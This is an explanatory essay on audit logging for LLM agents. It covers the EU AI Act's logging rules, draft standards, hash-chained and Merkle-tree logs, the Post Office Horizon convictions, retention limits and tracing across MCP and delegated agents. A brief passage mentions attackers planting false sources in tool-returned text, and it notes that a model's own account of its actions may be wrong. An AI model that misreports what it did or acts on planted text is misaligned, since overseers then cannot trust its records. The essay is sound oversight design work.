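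A history can also help explain a pattern across many cases. In the paper's other invented example, a health system uses an assistant called NoteAssist to draft doctors' notes, and its safety office notices that several patients received follow-up care late. The omission in any one of these notes might look like an ordinary oversight. By comparing the dates of the notes with the dates of template changes, the office could see whether the omissions began after a particular change.

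This would be a lead rather than proof, because BankGPT might have given the same advice with the old template. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that an audit trail shows the order of events but not their causes, and that the bank would still have to study other logs and interview staff to learn why the customer received that advice.

A supplier may also hold some of the history. If the bank rents its model from another company, that company may change the model without the bank's involvement. The paper suggests that suppliers could publish a signed reference to their own records, along with a few harmless details such as version numbers, and keep the rest private.

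Measures to protect privacy can reopen the gap that Proposition 1 describes. To limit personal data, the trail can store a hash of each conversation (a short code computed from the text) and a pointer to a fuller log with stricter access. The bank can use the hash to check that a copy of the conversation is genuine, but nobody can read the advice from it. If the bank deletes the fuller log and has no other copy, it can't establish what BankGPT recommended.

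Nian and colleagues object that this trail covers the model's lifecycle but not an agent's run, since its event types include fine-tuning and deployment but not tool calls, retries or delegation. The objection is fair, and an office using agents needs both kinds of record. The log of the housing refusal should identify the deployment that produced the refusal, and the model's history should show what that deployment consisted of.

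### The logging rule in EU law

Article 12 of the AI Act mostly lists the purposes of a log and leaves its contents open. Once the postponed high-risk rules apply, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime. It must be able to record events that help people notice when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially. The log must also help the provider monitor the system after it goes on the market and the deployer monitor it in use.

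Explaining a decision to the person affected is not on this list. The article doesn't specify fields for a benefits system, so it is unclear whether the housing office's agent must log the date of a payroll record. A claimant's lawyer could argue that repeated reliance on outdated evidence is a risk to people's rights, and that the log must make it detectable. The argument seems sound, but it would help the claimant only if the agent's developer had accepted it when designing the system.

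The rule is much more specific about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing their faces or other physical features with a database. The logs of these systems must contain at least:

- the date and time when each use started and ended
- the reference database against which the system checked its input
- the input data for which the search led to a match
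- the identity of the people who verified the result

If the police stopped the wrong person, an investigator could use these entries to find the image that produced the match, the watchlist used and the officers who confirmed the match. For a housing benefit decision, the equivalent entries would identify the payroll record, the version of the manual and the caseworker.

The list requires a system to log its input only when the search finds a match, which protects passers-by but makes it harder to investigate why the system missed somebody. It also omits the system's version and how close the match was, though a developer may log more than the minimum.

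### Two unfinished standards

The EU relies on technical standards to supply the missing detail. A harmonised standard is one that the EU has accepted for this purpose and cited in its Official Journal. If a high-risk system conforms to such a standard, the law presumes that it meets the corresponding requirements. The European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in 2023. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only the standard on quality management.

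Two of the unfinished standards, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, cover logging. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard supplies the technical foundations, and the European one fits them to the AI Act and creates the presumption of conformity. In June 2026, Smith reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached its final draft and that prEN 18229-1 had reached the enquiry stage, when CEN's members comment on it.

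CEN's European draft, *AI trustworthiness framework*, is forecast to be published on 30 May 2027, according to its catalogue entry. If it is published then, developers will have about six months to adapt before the high-risk rules apply to benefits systems.

Outsiders have limited access to this process. DIN, the German standards body, sells the European draft from €90.50 (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). In November 2026, the European Ombudsman called for more openness about how these standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

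The public parts of both drafts largely let the developer choose what to log, based on a risk assessment. The ISO/IEC draft says that a log "can" include inputs, outputs, decisions and errors, but it does not require all of them. It does require the technical documentation to justify the criteria for deciding which events are relevant and which of those to log. An auditor who found no payroll dates in the housing agent's log could then ask to see why the developer had considered them unnecessary.

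VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) summarises that draft's clause on what logs must capture. VDE is a German engineering association that sells advice on the subject, and the draft has since changed. According to the summary, most of the required information concerns errors: the error code, its severity, the operation that failed, any retries or fallbacks, and the recovery. From such a log, a reader could tell that the payroll tool had fallen back on a stored figure after a failed request. But if the tool returned an old figure without any request failing, every component would have worked as its programmers intended, and there would be no error to record.

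The European draft from CEN defines traceability narrowly for the purposes of Article 12. It means being able to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, in enough detail for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The housing agent could meet both conditions and still have refused this claim on old evidence.

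Other parts of the draft would help the claimant more. Its definition of an event includes an expected change "which does not occur", so a log could record that the agent drafted a refusal without checking the date of the evidence. This would partly solve the problem of telling skipped steps from unlogged ones. The draft also counts interference with fundamental rights as harm, which gives a developer reason to include wrongly refused benefits in the risk assessment. Another section covers continually reassessing which events to log.

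### Logging everything

The ISO/IEC draft states that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running. They could therefore log everything. Proposition 1 does not rule this out, because if the payroll tool returned a date and the harness saved every tool result in full, the date would be in the log. Logging everything would be a sensible precaution for an office that handles a few hundred claims a week.

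Even a full log of the agent would not be enough, because the harness can save only what reaches it. If the payroll tool drops the date before returning the figure, the log will lack the date. It will also lack a waiver that a manager grants by email, or a caseworker's reasons for approving a refusal.

Even a saved date may not be usable. If it appears only in a scanned payslip, someone has to copy it into its own field before a program can check the 60-day rule. Ojewale and colleagues warn that a system can generate millions of records, and the organisation then needs software to search them for possible violations.

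Full logs would also contain a lot of personal information, including every claimant's payslips. Nian and colleagues accept that detailed records can conflict with the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, which limits organisations to the personal data they need, but do not work out how to reconcile the two. As a compromise, the office could delete full tool results fairly soon and then keep only the fields that its rules require.

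### What careful logging costs

Other critics say that detailed, structured records add too much overhead. Nian and colleagues reply with measurements of Aegis, a tool that checks each tool call against policy before it runs and records the call, its result and the policy decision. Across 1,000 calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and for 99% of calls the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so users would be unlikely to notice the delay.

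Members of the same research group built Aegis. The measurements cover only delay, not storage, the work of connecting the log to the systems people use for approvals, or the time people must spend reading it.

Deciding which fields to keep may be the most work for a housing office. Someone has to go through the policy manual, list the facts each rule depends on, and repeat this when the manual changes. Section 4.2 might take a few minutes and add one short field to the log. A manual with several hundred rules could take weeks, and many of the rules would turn out to need human judgement. An office with little time could start with the rules that determine whether people receive money.

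Adding the date field would also be useful before an audit, because the harness needs it to reject old payroll records automatically.

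## Whether a log can be trusted, and how long it is kept

Suppose the housing office's log does include the date of the payroll record, but gives it as 2 May instead of 2 February. The office refused the claim on 2 June, so the record would appear to be 31 days old and the refusal would seem to comply with the 60-day rule. Someone at the office might have changed the date after the claimant complained. Any explanation drawn from the log would repeat the false date, and an auditor who checked the log against section 4.2 would report "comply" when the right answer was "violate".

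### Four levels of protection

Nian and colleagues grade a log's integrity from 0 to 3. At each level, an administrator who wants to change the payroll date has a different opportunity to do so.

| Level | Protection | What a dishonest administrator could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Nothing reveals a change to an entry | Edit the date in the database |
| 1: append-only | The storage system lets people add entries but not delete or reorder them | Get round the storage system's controls, because the entries themselves would show no sign of it |
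| 2: hash-chained | Each entry's hash depends on every entry before it | Edit the date and recalculate all the later hashes |
| 3: signed | A digital signature, made with a secret key, lets outsiders check who vouched for the entries | Edit, recalculate and sign again, if they have the key |

Few systems for agents get beyond the lower levels. Only two of the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed protected their records with cryptography or otherwise made tampering evident. The audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues propose, which uses a hash chain, is one of the exceptions.

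### How a hash chain exposes a change

SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a code of 64 characters whether the data is one word or a policy manual. Changing a single letter gives a very different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code.

In a hash chain, each record's hash covers both its own content and the previous record's hash. If Xᵢ is the content of record i, Cᵢ is its hash, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data together, the rule is:

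Cᵢ = H(Cᵢ₋₁ ‖ Xᵢ)

You can work out a toy version of the hash chain by hand. Each record becomes a number, and each new hash is the remainder after multiplying the previous hash by 31, adding the record's number and dividing by 997. The chain starts from 0. In the housing case, the numbers could be 42 for section 4.2, 202 for 2 February, 1 for a refusal and 58 for the caseworker's staff number. The administrator changes 202 to 502, for 2 May.

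| Record | Number | Original hash | Hash recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent retrieves section 4.2 | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| 2. The payroll tool returns a record dated 2 February | 202, changed to 502 | 507 | 807 |
| 3. The agent drafts a refusal | 1 | 763 | 93 |
| 4. The caseworker approves it | 58 | 780 | 947 |

If the administrator changes only the date, an auditor who recalculates the second hash gets 807 instead of the 507 in the log. The administrator could replace the 507 with 807, but then the third hash would be wrong, because 807 leads to 93 and the log has 763. To hide the change, the administrator has to recalculate every hash up to the end of the log. The last hash then changes from 780 to 947, and anyone who had written down 780 would know that something had changed.

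The toy function has only 997 possible results, so a forger could easily find a false record with the same hash as the true one. This is not feasible with SHA-256.

### Proving that one record belongs to a log

Checking a long hash chain takes a lot of work, because proving that one record belongs to it requires the operator to supply a hash or a record for every later step. Crosby and Wallach (2009) calculate in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that the proof for a randomly chosen event in a log of 80 million events takes an average of 40 million hashes, or about 800 megabytes.

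They avoid this with a kind of hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. The software hashes each record, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this until only one hash remains. This last hash, called the root, changes if any record changes.

Certificate Transparency uses almost the same structure. It is a system of public logs that helps website owners notice when someone has issued a security certificate for their site without their knowledge. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, the document that specifies the system's second version, illustrate the tree with seven records. To prove that the fourth record is in the log, the operator supplies three hashes:

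- the hash of the third record
- the joint hash of the first and second records
- the joint hash of the fifth, sixth and seventh records

The person checking hashes the fourth record and combines the result with each of these in turn. If the final result matches the root, the record was in the log.

The proof needs about one hash per level of the tree, and each level has half as many hashes as the one below. A log of a million records has 20 levels above the records' own hashes (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), so the proof takes about 20 hashes. In Crosby and Wallach's log of 80 million events, a complete proof was about 3 kilobytes. The housing office could use such a proof to show the claimant that her record was in the log without revealing anyone else's.

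A similar proof shows that nobody has changed the log's earlier records. Suppose an auditor saved the root when the log had three records, and the log now has seven. The operator supplies the hashes of the third and fourth records, the joint hash of the first two and the joint hash of the last three. The auditor can recalculate both the old root and the new one from these four hashes. If both match, the first three records have not changed.

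### What an intact log leaves open

A hash chain or tree does not show that an entry was true when the system wrote it. Crosby and Wallach assume that programs behave correctly when they send events to the log, and accept that a malicious one could insert garbage. If the payroll tool had returned another person's income, the housing office's log would preserve the wrong figure.

A hash chain also cannot show that the log is complete. If the harness never recorded a failed payroll lookup, the hashes would still match. An administrator could delete the last record of the chain above, and the remaining three would form a valid chain ending in 763. Only someone who knew that the chain had ended in 780 would notice.

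Signatures do not protect against an operator who rebuilds the whole chain. A signature shows that somebody with the secret key vouched for the log, and the housing office would normally hold its own key, so it could sign the rebuilt log. A signature also cannot certify that a record was unmodified before the signing, as Nian and colleagues point out. If the office introduced signatures in July, they would be no evidence that June's records were genuine.

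Giving hashes to an outsider makes it much harder for the office to hide that it has rebuilt the log. Every evening, the office could send its latest hash to an ombudsman or an accounting firm. The hash reveals nothing useful about the claimants, but if the office later changed an entry made before that evening, its log would no longer match the outsider's copy. Crosby and Wallach suggest publishing hashes in a newspaper. The office could also print the latest hash in each decision letter, so that the claimant would have evidence of what the log contained.

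This makes the scale from 0 to 3 a poor guide to how well a log resists tampering by the organisation that keeps it. A signed log scores 3, but the organisation can replace it if it holds the signing key. An unsigned hash chain scores 2, yet it would expose the same change if an outsider held its latest hash.

With a daily deposit, an administrator still has until the evening to change that day's entries. A dishonest operator could also keep two versions of the log and show them to different auditors. Laurie and colleagues concede that Certificate Transparency's own checks don't prevent this, so users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Publishing the hash where everyone can see it, or having auditors compare the hashes they have received, would expose the second version.

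Crosby and Wallach point out that tampering goes undetected if nobody examines the log. Their scheme needs at least one honest auditor, though the auditor can check a random sample. The scheme cannot stop an operator from destroying the log altogether, which is a reason to keep copies elsewhere.

### The Post Office and Horizon

The British Post Office runs many of its branches through sub-postmasters, who are responsible for their branches' accounts. In 1999 it began introducing Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office treated it as the sub-postmaster's debt and often as a crime. According to the Law Gazette, courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from the faulty system.

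A change in the law had made this evidence easier to use. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required proof that a computer had been working properly. In 1995 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, consulted on replacing this requirement with a presumption that computers work correctly. Computer Weekly reports that the Post Office was among the prosecuting organisations that responded. Parliament's repeal of section 69 took effect in 2000. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that courts in England and Wales have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

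Sub-postmasters could in theory rebut the presumption by showing that Horizon was faulty, but Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* points out that they were not IT experts and lacked the forensic accounting skills to locate a fault. The Post Office and Fujitsu controlled the system and its records. The judge in the trial of Seema Misra, one of the convicted sub-postmasters, did not recognise the problem either.

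In December 2019, the High Court ruled on a civil claim by Alan Bates and other sub-postmasters. It found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing.

A hash chain would not have fixed Horizon's bugs. If Horizon miscalculated a balance and then logged it, the chain would have protected the wrong figure. A prosecutor could then have called the record tamper-evident, which might have made the evidence more persuasive.

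If Fujitsu staff had remotely edited an old entry, a hash chain would have exposed the edit, provided an outsider held the hashes. If they had corrected a balance by adding a new transaction, the chain would have treated it as an ordinary record. The log would also have needed to show who added the transaction, and the sub-postmaster would have needed access to that entry.

Britain has not yet abolished the presumption. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence about it in January 2025, citing the Horizon convictions. In March 2026, the House of Lords debated an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have removed the presumption. Under the amendment, courts could have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable.

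Baroness Chakrabarti, who had proposed the amendment, withdrew it after discussions with the minister. In Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who has long campaigned for the sub-postmasters, said his impression was that the minister meant to deal with the issue through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead. He was willing to accept this but said it left in place "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable". He also asked for changes to the rules for civil cases. The UK Parliament's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026) page shows that the bill became law on 8 May, so any change to how criminal courts test such evidence now depends on the Criminal Procedure Rules.

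One objection to abolishing the presumption is that computers are now so widely used that proving each one works could slow down every trial. Lord Arbuthnot answered with examples from a letter the minister had sent him. France requires digital evidence to be "reliable and unaltered", Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India requires authentication under a statutory process. He said the criminal courts in these countries still function.

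The French formula usefully separates the question of whether a log is unaltered from the question of whether it is reliable, while the English presumption treats them as one. Hashes can help show that a log is unaltered, but only tests of the system and its inputs can show that it is reliable. The presumption is especially unsuitable for LLM agents because an agent can invent a fact while every component is operating as its engineers intended. A court could then correctly find that the computer was working even though the record was false.

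Parallel Parliament records that, in the same debate, Baroness Kidron asked how someone could challenge a computer error without proper access to the system that produced it. Even access does little good if the records no longer exist. Before Horizon, some branches used a program called Capture, which ran from floppy disks and also contained errors. When Lord Beamish, a Labour peer, first raised the matter, the Post Office had no information on the program, and campaigners had to piece together the details. The first Capture case was only just reaching the Court of Appeal in March 2026. In one of the cases going to court, the sub-postmaster has died and her elderly husband is waiting for the result.

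### Six months of logs

The EU AI Act sets a much shorter minimum retention period than the Capture cases would have needed. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, Article 26(6) requires a deployer such as the housing office to keep the logs that its high-risk AI system generates automatically for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and for at least six months. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* shows that Article 19 sets the same minimum for the provider, the company that develops the system. The EU has postponed the part of the Act that contains both articles, so they apply to benefits systems from December 2027 at the earliest.

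Keeping a log for six months may be enough for an ordinary appeal. In Germany, people normally have one month to object to an official decision on benefits. But six months is much too short for many lawsuits. The standard German limitation period for civil claims is three years, counted from the end of the year in which the claim arose and the person learned of it. In England, people generally have six years to sue for breach of contract. CK, the customer refused a €10 phone contract, won a ruling from an Austrian court in October 2019 and was still trying to get a proper explanation in February 2025.

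People may also take a long time to realise they have grounds for complaint. If the housing office refused a claim in June and deleted the log in December, the claimant might discover the four-month-old payroll record only when she applied again the following June. By then the office could no longer show what the agent had received.

The words "appropriate to the intended purpose" could require the office to keep its logs for longer. People are entitled to contest the benefit decisions that the agent helps to make, so a sensible period would at least cover the time they have to do so. But the Act doesn't say this, and an office that wants to save money on storage could treat six months as the normal period. At a minimum, it should stop automatically deleting a claimant's records as soon as she complains.

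Both articles cover only logs under the organisation's control. If the office's agent uses a model through the model company's programming interface (API), that company may keep its own copy of the prompts and replies, but it would be unwise to rely on this copy. In 2025, OpenAI's API documentation gave 30 days as the default limit for logs the company kept to detect abuse, so under that limit the copy would be gone if a claimant complained after six weeks. The office can save the same text in its harness and set its own retention period.

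### Deleting data from a log that must not change

The longer the office keeps its logs, the longer it holds the claimant's payslips and other personal data. The GDPR requires organisations to delete such data when they no longer need it, and gives people a right to have it erased in some circumstances.

Each law seems to make exceptions for the other. The AI Act's minimum applies unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. The GDPR's right to erasure has exceptions for data an organisation needs for a legal duty or for legal claims. The office can therefore probably refuse to erase the logs during the first six months, and for longer if there is a dispute. Once those reasons no longer apply, it has to delete the data.

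Lawful deletion is a problem for a simple hash chain. If the office deleted the payroll date from the second record in the toy example, nobody could recalculate the 507, and the deletion would look like tampering.

The office can avoid the problem by storing each record in an ordinary database and putting only a hash of it in the chain. When a record is due for deletion, the office could delete it and keep the hash. The chain would still be valid, because later hashes depend on the record's hash and not on the record itself. Crosby and Wallach's tree allows something similar, since a small stub containing a hash can replace a record.

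A plain hash may reveal what the office deleted. If the hash covered only a monthly income in whole euros, someone could hash every figure from 0 to 10,000 and see which one matched. The office should add a long random number to each record before hashing it, and delete that number along with the record. Until it deletes both, the hash may well count as personal data, because the office can link it to the claimant.

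An auditor also needs to know that the office deleted only what it was supposed to delete. Crosby and Wallach's "safe deletion" method starts by flagging certain records as important. Each branch of the tree carries a flag if any record below it does, and the hashes also cover the flags. The office could delete whole unflagged branches and still prove that they contained no flagged records.

However, the office has to set the flags correctly from the beginning, because changing one later would look like tampering, so it cannot wait for a complaint before flagging a claim. It could flag every refusal when the agent drafts it, since people are most likely to dispute refusals, and delete the records of successful claims sooner. But it would then have deleted the records of a claimant who received too little money and noticed only a year later.

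Even when the office deletes data properly, deletion limits what can be checked later. As with BankGPT's conversations, the remaining hash can only confirm that a copy is genuine, and here someone must still have both an exact copy and the random number. Nian and colleagues mention this kind of cryptographic commitment as a possible way to resolve the conflict with privacy, but do not establish whether it preserves enough for an audit.

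The office could send the claimant a copy of the record and the random number with the refusal letter. She could keep them for as long as she liked, and the office could delete its own copy on schedule. Years later, she could show that the record matched a hash in the log. This would prove that the office had used a payroll record from 2 February, even if the office no longer had that information.

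## Recording what an agent did: tool calls, memory and delegation

Hashes and retention rules protect only records that exist. While the housing office's agent works on a claim, the harness passes policy text to the model, sends a request to the payroll tool, receives a figure back, and sends a draft to the caseworker.

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, call these movements state transfers and list what the harness should record at each one. They want the harness's code to write the records, because a model's account of what it read or why it acted may be wrong. They also want the records stored where the agent cannot change them.

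### One run, step by step

A run begins when the harness assembles the model's input. For a housing claim, this could include the claim form, the office's instructions to the agent, descriptions of the available tools and notes the agent saved from earlier runs. The harness can store all this text, or store hashes in place of the parts that rarely change. Hashes save space, but the office then has to keep every version of its instructions, or nobody can read what the model received.

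If the model replies with a tool call, the harness should save the arguments (the values passed to the tool) exactly as the model wrote them. For a payroll lookup, these could be the claimant's number and a month. If the lookup returned February's income when the decision needed May's, a reviewer can check the saved month to see whether the agent entered the wrong month or the payroll tool returned the wrong record.

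When a tool returns data, the harness should save the data, its source and the call that produced it. It should not take the source from the returned text, because an attacker can write a false source into a document or web page. Shah and Kathrotia recommend tying each result to the call the harness made.

The log should also record failed attempts, such as a lookup that times out. For a blocked call, it should record the rule that blocked it and what the agent tried next.

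A useful record of an approval shows who approved, which draft they saw, when they opened it and when they approved it. Shah and Kathrotia also want the harness to count how often the agent has used each approval, so that the agent cannot use permission for one refusal to issue three unnoticed. They report that when researchers replayed existing agent logs through a rule-checking program, the logs rarely contained approvals and never contained timestamps. Nobody could tell from such logs whether a caseworker had approved a refusal before or after it went out.

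Memory can carry a mistake from one claim to another. Suppose the agent saved the note "payroll figures are reliable, no payslip needed" at the end of a claim in April, and the harness loaded it in June. A log of the June run would contain the note but not its origin. So when the agent writes to memory, the harness should record the text the note came from, what wrote it and how far the office trusts the source. If the agent later merges notes, the harness should record which notes it merged and which it replaced.

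Shah and Kathrotia add that as long as the note exists, the office must keep the parts of the April transcript it was based on. This makes deletion harder, because keeping a note in memory for three years would mean keeping part of another claimant's file for just as long. It would be simpler to stop the agent from saving notes about individual claims.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long run the harness may also replace older text with a summary, which is called compaction. The payroll result "€2,140, record dated 2 February" might become "monthly income €2,140". If the model then drafted a refusal, it would do so without the date. Someone who saw only the original payroll result and the refusal would think the model had been given the date and overlooked it. To prevent this mistake, the harness should save each summary, a link to the full text it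 replaced, and a list of the identifiers and user instructions that the summary kept or dropped. The office would have to add dates of evidence to that list.

Some harnesses can also undo steps. They should record which files, messages and memories they restored, because undoing a step in the agent's history doesn't unsend an email.

### The housing refusal as a trace

Here is a possible trace of the refusal, in which the first payroll lookup fails.

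| Record | Parent | Time on 2 June | Event | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 10:13:40 | The run starts | Claim number, agent version, model, hashes of the instructions |
| 2 | 1 | 10:13:46 | The agent retrieves the rule | Full text of section 4.2, manual version 7 |
| 3 | 1 | 10:13:52 | The agent looks up the income | Month requested: May. Result: timed out |
| 4 | 1 | 10:14:05 | The agent tries again | Month requested: latest available. Income: €2,140. **Record date: 2 February** |
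| 5 | 1 | 10:14:19 | The agent drafts a refusal | Reason given: income above the limit in section 4.2 |
| 6 | 5 | 10:16:02 | The caseworker approves it | Staff number 58. Draft opened at 10:15:56 |

The field in bold shows that the income record was stale, because 2 February was 120 days before the refusal. The requested months show how the agent came to use the old figure. After the timeout, it stopped asking for May and accepted whatever was available.

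The trace also shows that the caseworker had the draft open for six seconds. The text returned by the payroll tool included the date, and the agent refused the claim anyway, but the trace doesn't show whether the model used the date.

### Identifiers and parent links

Tracing software gives every record from the same run a shared trace identifier. Each record, or span, covers one operation and has its own identifier and that of the parent operation that started it. An office that handles many claims at once cannot assemble a trace by sorting records by time, because this would mix records from different claims and computers' clocks can differ.

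When one program calls another, it has to pass these identifiers on. A web standard called W3C Trace Context puts them into a single line of text, such as this one:

00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01

The 00 is the format version. The 32 characters after it identify the trace, and the next 16 identify the parent span. The program that receives this line keeps the trace identifier, creates an identifier for its own span, and sends the new identifier as the parent when it calls anything else.

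The 01 at the end means the caller may have recorded its span. Monitoring systems often keep only a sample of traces, which is enough to find out why a service is slow. A housing office would have to keep the trace of every refusal, because any refused claimant might complain.

Parent links show which operation started another, but not what information each operation used. Nian and colleagues point out that a reader has to infer this. In the table, the payroll lookup and the draft refusal have the same parent, but no link connects them to each other. Shah and Kathrotia's record format would fill this gap by listing the pieces of text that went into and came out of each step. Even then, the record would show only that the payroll result was in the model's input when it wrote the refusal.

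### What OpenTelemetry leaves out by default

Software from different companies can contribute to one trace more easily if it uses the same names for the same things. The open-source project OpenTelemetry publishes such names in its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, which defines fields for the conversation and for the agent's identifier, version and data source. It has separate fields for the model requested and the model that generated the response, because a request for a general name such as "gpt-4" can go to a specific version such as "gpt-4-0613".

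OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording the tool's name and an identifier for each tool call, and requires recording the type of error if the call fails. Recording the arguments and result is optional, and the document warns that they may contain sensitive information. It also advises against recording the model's instructions, inputs and outputs by default.

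If the housing office kept these defaults, its trace would show that a payroll lookup ran at 10:14:05 and succeeded, but not the €2,140 figure or the 2 February date, so nobody could use it to check the 60-day rule. The defaults are reasonable for their main purpose. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* begins with an agent that takes 45 seconds to answer a simple question, a problem programmers can investigate with timings alone.

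For systems in live use with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately, under stricter access controls, and putting a reference to it in the trace. It also advises running the code that does this even for traces that sampling leaves out. This approach would suit the housing office well. As of April 2026, however, OpenTelemetry had planned but not yet defined a common format for the references. Its standard operations then included retrieving documents and running tools, but not approving a draft, writing to memory or compacting the input. The office could invent its own names for these, but other companies' software would not recognise them.

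The conventions are still changing. Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had not officially released them there as of 21 August. An office that expects to read its logs years later should record which version of the conventions it used.

### What the Model Context Protocol standardises

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools. A client in the harness sends requests, and a server run by the tool's supplier answers them. In July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. The protocol is clearly widespread, though downloads are a poor measure of how many organisations use it.

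The 28 July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol requires every request to have an identifier and the response to repeat it, so a harness can match each result to its call (Model Context Protocol, *Overview*, 2026). The protocol also reserves a field for W3C trace identifiers. Fixing the field's name lets traces match up across different software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026), but clients do not have to send the field.

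Clients and servers should also send their names and versions, but the protocol doesn't verify these. A payroll server's name in the housing office's log is whatever the server's operator chose, and the MCP specification warns against relying on it for security decisions.

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) removes the session identifier that used to group related requests. Each request must now be self-contained, so the optional trace identifier becomes more important for anyone reconstructing a run. To keep state between calls, a server can issue a reference that the model passes back as an ordinary argument. This helps auditors because the reference then appears in any log that includes arguments.

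Retries can make the log confusing. If the connection breaks while a server is answering over the web, the client must send the request again with a new identifier. This does little harm for a payroll lookup. But if the tool pays benefits, the office's log could contain two payment requests and one answer, and the office would have to ask the supplier whether the tool had paid twice.

MCP has its own logging feature, through which a server can send the client messages about what it is doing. The July version deprecates this feature, so it still works but new software should not adopt it. Model Context Protocol (2026) allows the feature to be removed starting with the first version published on or after 28 July 2027. Until then, a server may send log messages only for requests in which the client asks for them. The Model Context Protocol documentation for Python programmers states that "Nothing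 in-protocol replaces it". Suppliers should instead write to their program's ordinary error output or use OpenTelemetry. If the payroll tool runs on the supplier's computers, the messages will usually stay there unless the supplier agrees to share them.

MCP also doesn't specify which calls an organisation must store, for how long, or who may read them, and it doesn't require a payroll tool to return a date. But a tool can publish an output schema, a machine-readable description of what it returns, so the housing office could refuse to buy a payroll tool whose schema doesn't require a record date.

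*The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* (Duraphe, 2026) credits the new version with better control over which agents can reach which systems, but criticises it for lacking built-in standards for tracing and logging. The criticism is a little too strong on tracing, given the reserved field, but fair on logging, because an organisation can follow the whole protocol without keeping any record of what its agents did.

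### How delegation breaks the chain

If the housing office runs the only agent, the agent's harness can record every call. But if the office hands income checks to a verification company's agent, and that agent uses a payroll bureau's tool, each of the three organisations will hold only part of the trace.

| Organisation | What its log contains | What its log lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Housing office | The request for an income check, the answer of €2,140 and the refusal | The payroll lookups and the date of the record |
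| Verification company | The timeout, the second lookup and the record of 2 February | The 60-day rule and the refusal |
| Payroll bureau | The request for the latest record and the record it sent | Who needed the figure and why |

None of these logs would reveal a violation by itself. Detecting one requires checking the verification company's date against the office's rule, and neither organization has both. The payroll bureau supplied exactly what the other company's agent requested.

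Nian and colleagues describe a similar case in which agent A gives a task to agent B. Agent B picks a third-party add-on, which calls an outside service and receives sensitive data. The log records agent B as the caller, but not that agent A started the task or that agent B chose the add-on during the run. An auditor would naturally start with agent B's operator and might never trace the task back to agent A.

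An auditor would need a shared identifier to join the three housing logs. If the verification company's agent started a new trace when the request arrived, the auditor would have to match records by time and income figure, which is unreliable when many people earn similar amounts. The companies would also need to have kept their records and be willing to hand them over. Before it connects the agents, a housing office could write contracts that require a shared identifier, require the companies to keep and hand over their records, and require the date to be returned with every income figure.

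### A draft architecture for shared records

Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose that each participant record its own part of the work and pass on enough information to link the records. They published the proposal in May 2026 as an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It has four types of record:

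- Interaction records contain what people asked for, approved or refused.
- Action records describe what happened at the point where an action took effect.
- Delegation records state who gave authority to whom, for what and until when.
- Authorisation transition records show when an agent's permissions changed and what caused the change.

The records share a trace identifier, and each refers to the event before it. They can also include a delegation chain, which lists the person and agents the authority passed through. Kuehlewind and Birkholz say W3C Trace Context would need extending to carry this information, because its identifiers don't show on whose behalf a program is acting.

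For the housing claim, the payroll bureau would keep its own record of the request it received. An auditor could compare this with the verification agent's account of what it sent and investigate any difference. The proposal also lets participants register important records with an independent log, which would make it harder for a participant to change its records later.

Tracking permissions over time can expose problems that a list of actions would not show. The draft's sample records happen to include an example. In one record, an agent with permission to write to the calendar creates an event at 10:00. In another, with the same trace identifier, the user grants that permission at 10:02. The samples are only meant to illustrate the format, but if they came from a real run, an auditor would have to ask how the agent had permission two minutes before the user granted it.

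The shared identifiers create privacy risks. Companies could use them to follow a person's activity across several services, and the delegation chain could reveal who else took part. The payroll bureau, for example, might learn that the housing claimant had applied for benefits. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest replacing the chain with an opaque code when a request leaves an organisation. Only that organisation could then translate the code back, so an auditor would again depend on its cooperation.

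According to the draft, its design cannot handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or all the operators colluding to deceive an auditor. The draft is also a long way from a usable standard. Its field names are placeholders, the detailed specifications have yet to be written, and the May version expired on 19 November 2026.

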